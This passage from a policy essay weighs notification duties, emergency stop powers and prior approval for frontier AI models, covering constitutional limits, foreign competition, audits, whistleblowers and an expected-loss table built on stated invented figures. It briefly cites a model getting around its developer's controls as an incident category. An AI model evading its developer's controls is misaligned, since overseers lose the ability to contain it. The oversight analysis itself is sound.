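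If a model can go on sale once the review deadline passes, the developer gains from a slow review, and an understaffed office lets models through without proper scrutiny. If the model must stay off the market until officials act, they can block it indefinitely by doing nothing. A workable compromise would be a short automatic hold that ends unless officials persuade a judge to extend it. The government would then have to produce evidence, and the company could not win just by waiting for a busy office to miss a deadline.

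Opponents of a stopping power sometimes overstate the constitutional limits on it. Mark and Scher think that freedom of speech probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a system for approving releases if it had proper procedural safeguards. The government would find it much harder to classify AI research as secret, because a court would normally allow that only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

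One precedent involves the same kind of law the government used against Anthropic. In the 1990s, a researcher named Bernstein wrote an encryption program and challenged the requirement to get an export license before publishing it. A district court agreed that the requirement restricted his speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and the case ended without a binding ruling. A developer could use that distinction to defend a published paper about its model more easily than to defend the model itself.

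The larger legal obstacle is where the power would come from. Courts expect Congress to authorize an agency clearly before it decides a question of great economic and political importance, so Mark and Scher conclude that requiring approval for AI models would need a new statute. They also advise legislators to define what a company is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because the government owes a company fair procedures before taking away something the company already has. A developer would have a stronger claim if the government withdrew a model already on sale than if it delayed one that had never been released.

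### Foreign rivals

A stop in the United States would not bind developers in China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI work on frontier models. How much this matters depends on the length of the stop and the size of the American lead. If foreign rivals are six months behind, a 30-day hold on release uses up at most a sixth of the lead, and less if the company keeps developing the model under guard. A year's halt to training could eliminate the lead. The objection is therefore much stronger against long or frequent stops than against a short emergency power.

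Release can also help a rival. Foreign governments and criminals can use a model once it is on sale, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Mark and Scher argue that controls on release could protect American competitiveness for this reason. European law is another partial answer because it covers any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Neither approach would reach a foreign laboratory that built a dangerous model for its own government.

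### Will developers test less and tell less?

The game-theory example raises the most troubling objection for danger notifications, which is that giving governments the power to stop models would make developers look for fewer dangers and report fewer of those they found. Companies did not obviously become less open after June 2026, but there would be no record of any test results they hid.

The easiest way for a developer to avoid having to notify the government of a danger is not to test for it. A duty to run specified tests by a set date would remove that option. LawAI similarly proposes requiring developers to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also prefers categories based on events anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, to ones that require a company to judge whether risk has "materially" increased.

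Someone must then check that the company ran the tests properly. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Auditors must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and the company may not make their pay depend on the result. These audits are better than relying on a company's word, but they will mainly check whether the company followed the law and its own framework, so a company with weak thresholds could pass. A yearly audit may also come months after a dangerous model goes on sale. Outside testers who repeat the most important tests before release would be more useful to an official deciding how to respond to a warning.

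Employees who are legally protected when they report dangers are a cheaper check, and they can act at any time. A manager who wants to hide a result must consider that anyone who saw it could report it. This works best if employees know in advance which results require notification, because few people will risk their careers over a dispute about whether a risk is "material".

Governments can also reward candor. LawAI suggests that the European AI Office could treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and respond with monitoring instead of fines. Governments could treat danger notifications the same way, but the leniency should apply only to penalties, not to decisions about whether to stop a model.

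### One notification under three laws

Suppose a developer's tests on day 1 suggest that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The results vary, so the developer cannot be certain that the model has crossed its threshold. The developer plans to release the model on day 21.

Under California's current law, the company might not have to report anything until its next quarterly summary, and it could release the model before then. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release, though. The comparison instead assumes that a stronger duty to notify is in place, like the one LawAI recommends, and that the other two systems include it.

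| Time | Duty to tell only | Narrow emergency power | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | Company notifies officials | Company notifies officials, who send in evaluators | Company notifies a regulator that has followed the model since before training |
| Days 4 to 14 | Officials ask for test results and warn power companies, banks and software makers | The same, while evaluators repeat the tests | The same, while the regulator repeats the tests and adds requirements |
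| Days 15 to 20 | Officials ask the company to wait | Evaluators report; Commerce takes the evidence to a judge | Company improves its safeguards and submits new evidence |
| Day 21 | Company decides whether to release | Judge decides whether to order a temporary stop | No release without approval |
| Day 30 | The model may be on sale, but some targets have had weeks to prepare | The model is off the market if the judge acted in time | The model is off the market until it passes |

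If a company is only required to notify the government, nearly all the benefit comes in the first three weeks, when software makers can fix flaws and banks can tighten their defenses, much as Mythos's partners did. If the company refuses to wait, officials cannot compel it to.

The emergency power depends on a tight schedule. If the evaluators get access on day 4 and need ten days, they finish on day 14 and may take until day 17 to report under Anthropic's 72-hour rule. If Commerce then needs two days to prepare its case, the judge has two days left before the release. If the evaluators need an extra week, the model will already be on sale. A judge could still order the company to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but an order would be useless if the company had published the weights. An emergency law therefore needs an automatic hold from the moment of notification, or a quick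 way to get a temporary order. The hold would have to apply equally to dangers that evaluators or employees report, or it would punish only companies that come forward.

Prior approval makes the notification less important, because a company that withholds its results only delays its own release, but safe models have to wait too. Salvador lists unapproved use, such as internal use, as one of the main problems for such a system. The company's own staff might be running the model throughout the 30 days, and a law that controls only release would not cover that.

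To show what the choice depends on, the table gives the expected loss per model at different levels of honesty. It uses the same invented figures: 2% of models are dangerous, a hold or review causes a loss of 1, and a full stop adds a loss of 5. It also assumes that tests are always accurate.

| Share of dangerous models that developers report | Duty to tell, with preparation and a request to stop | Emergency power | Prior approval |
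|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.03 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.10 |

If developers report every dangerous model, an emergency power works far better than requiring prior approval for all models. Prior approval works better if they report fewer than about 48% of dangerous models. Cheaper reviews would strengthen the case for prior approval, but its expected loss would rise to about 1.6 if reviewers missed a quarter of dangerous models.

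The rows are not equally likely under each law. Developers who face only a duty to tell have less to fear from an honest report, so they might report every danger, but they might report only half if the government could order them to stop. The expected loss would then be 1.06 under the emergency power and 1.03 under the duty to tell, so the government would have gained nothing from its extra authority. Required tests, auditors and protections for employees who report dangers would keep the share higher, but they would have to be working before the emergency power took effect.
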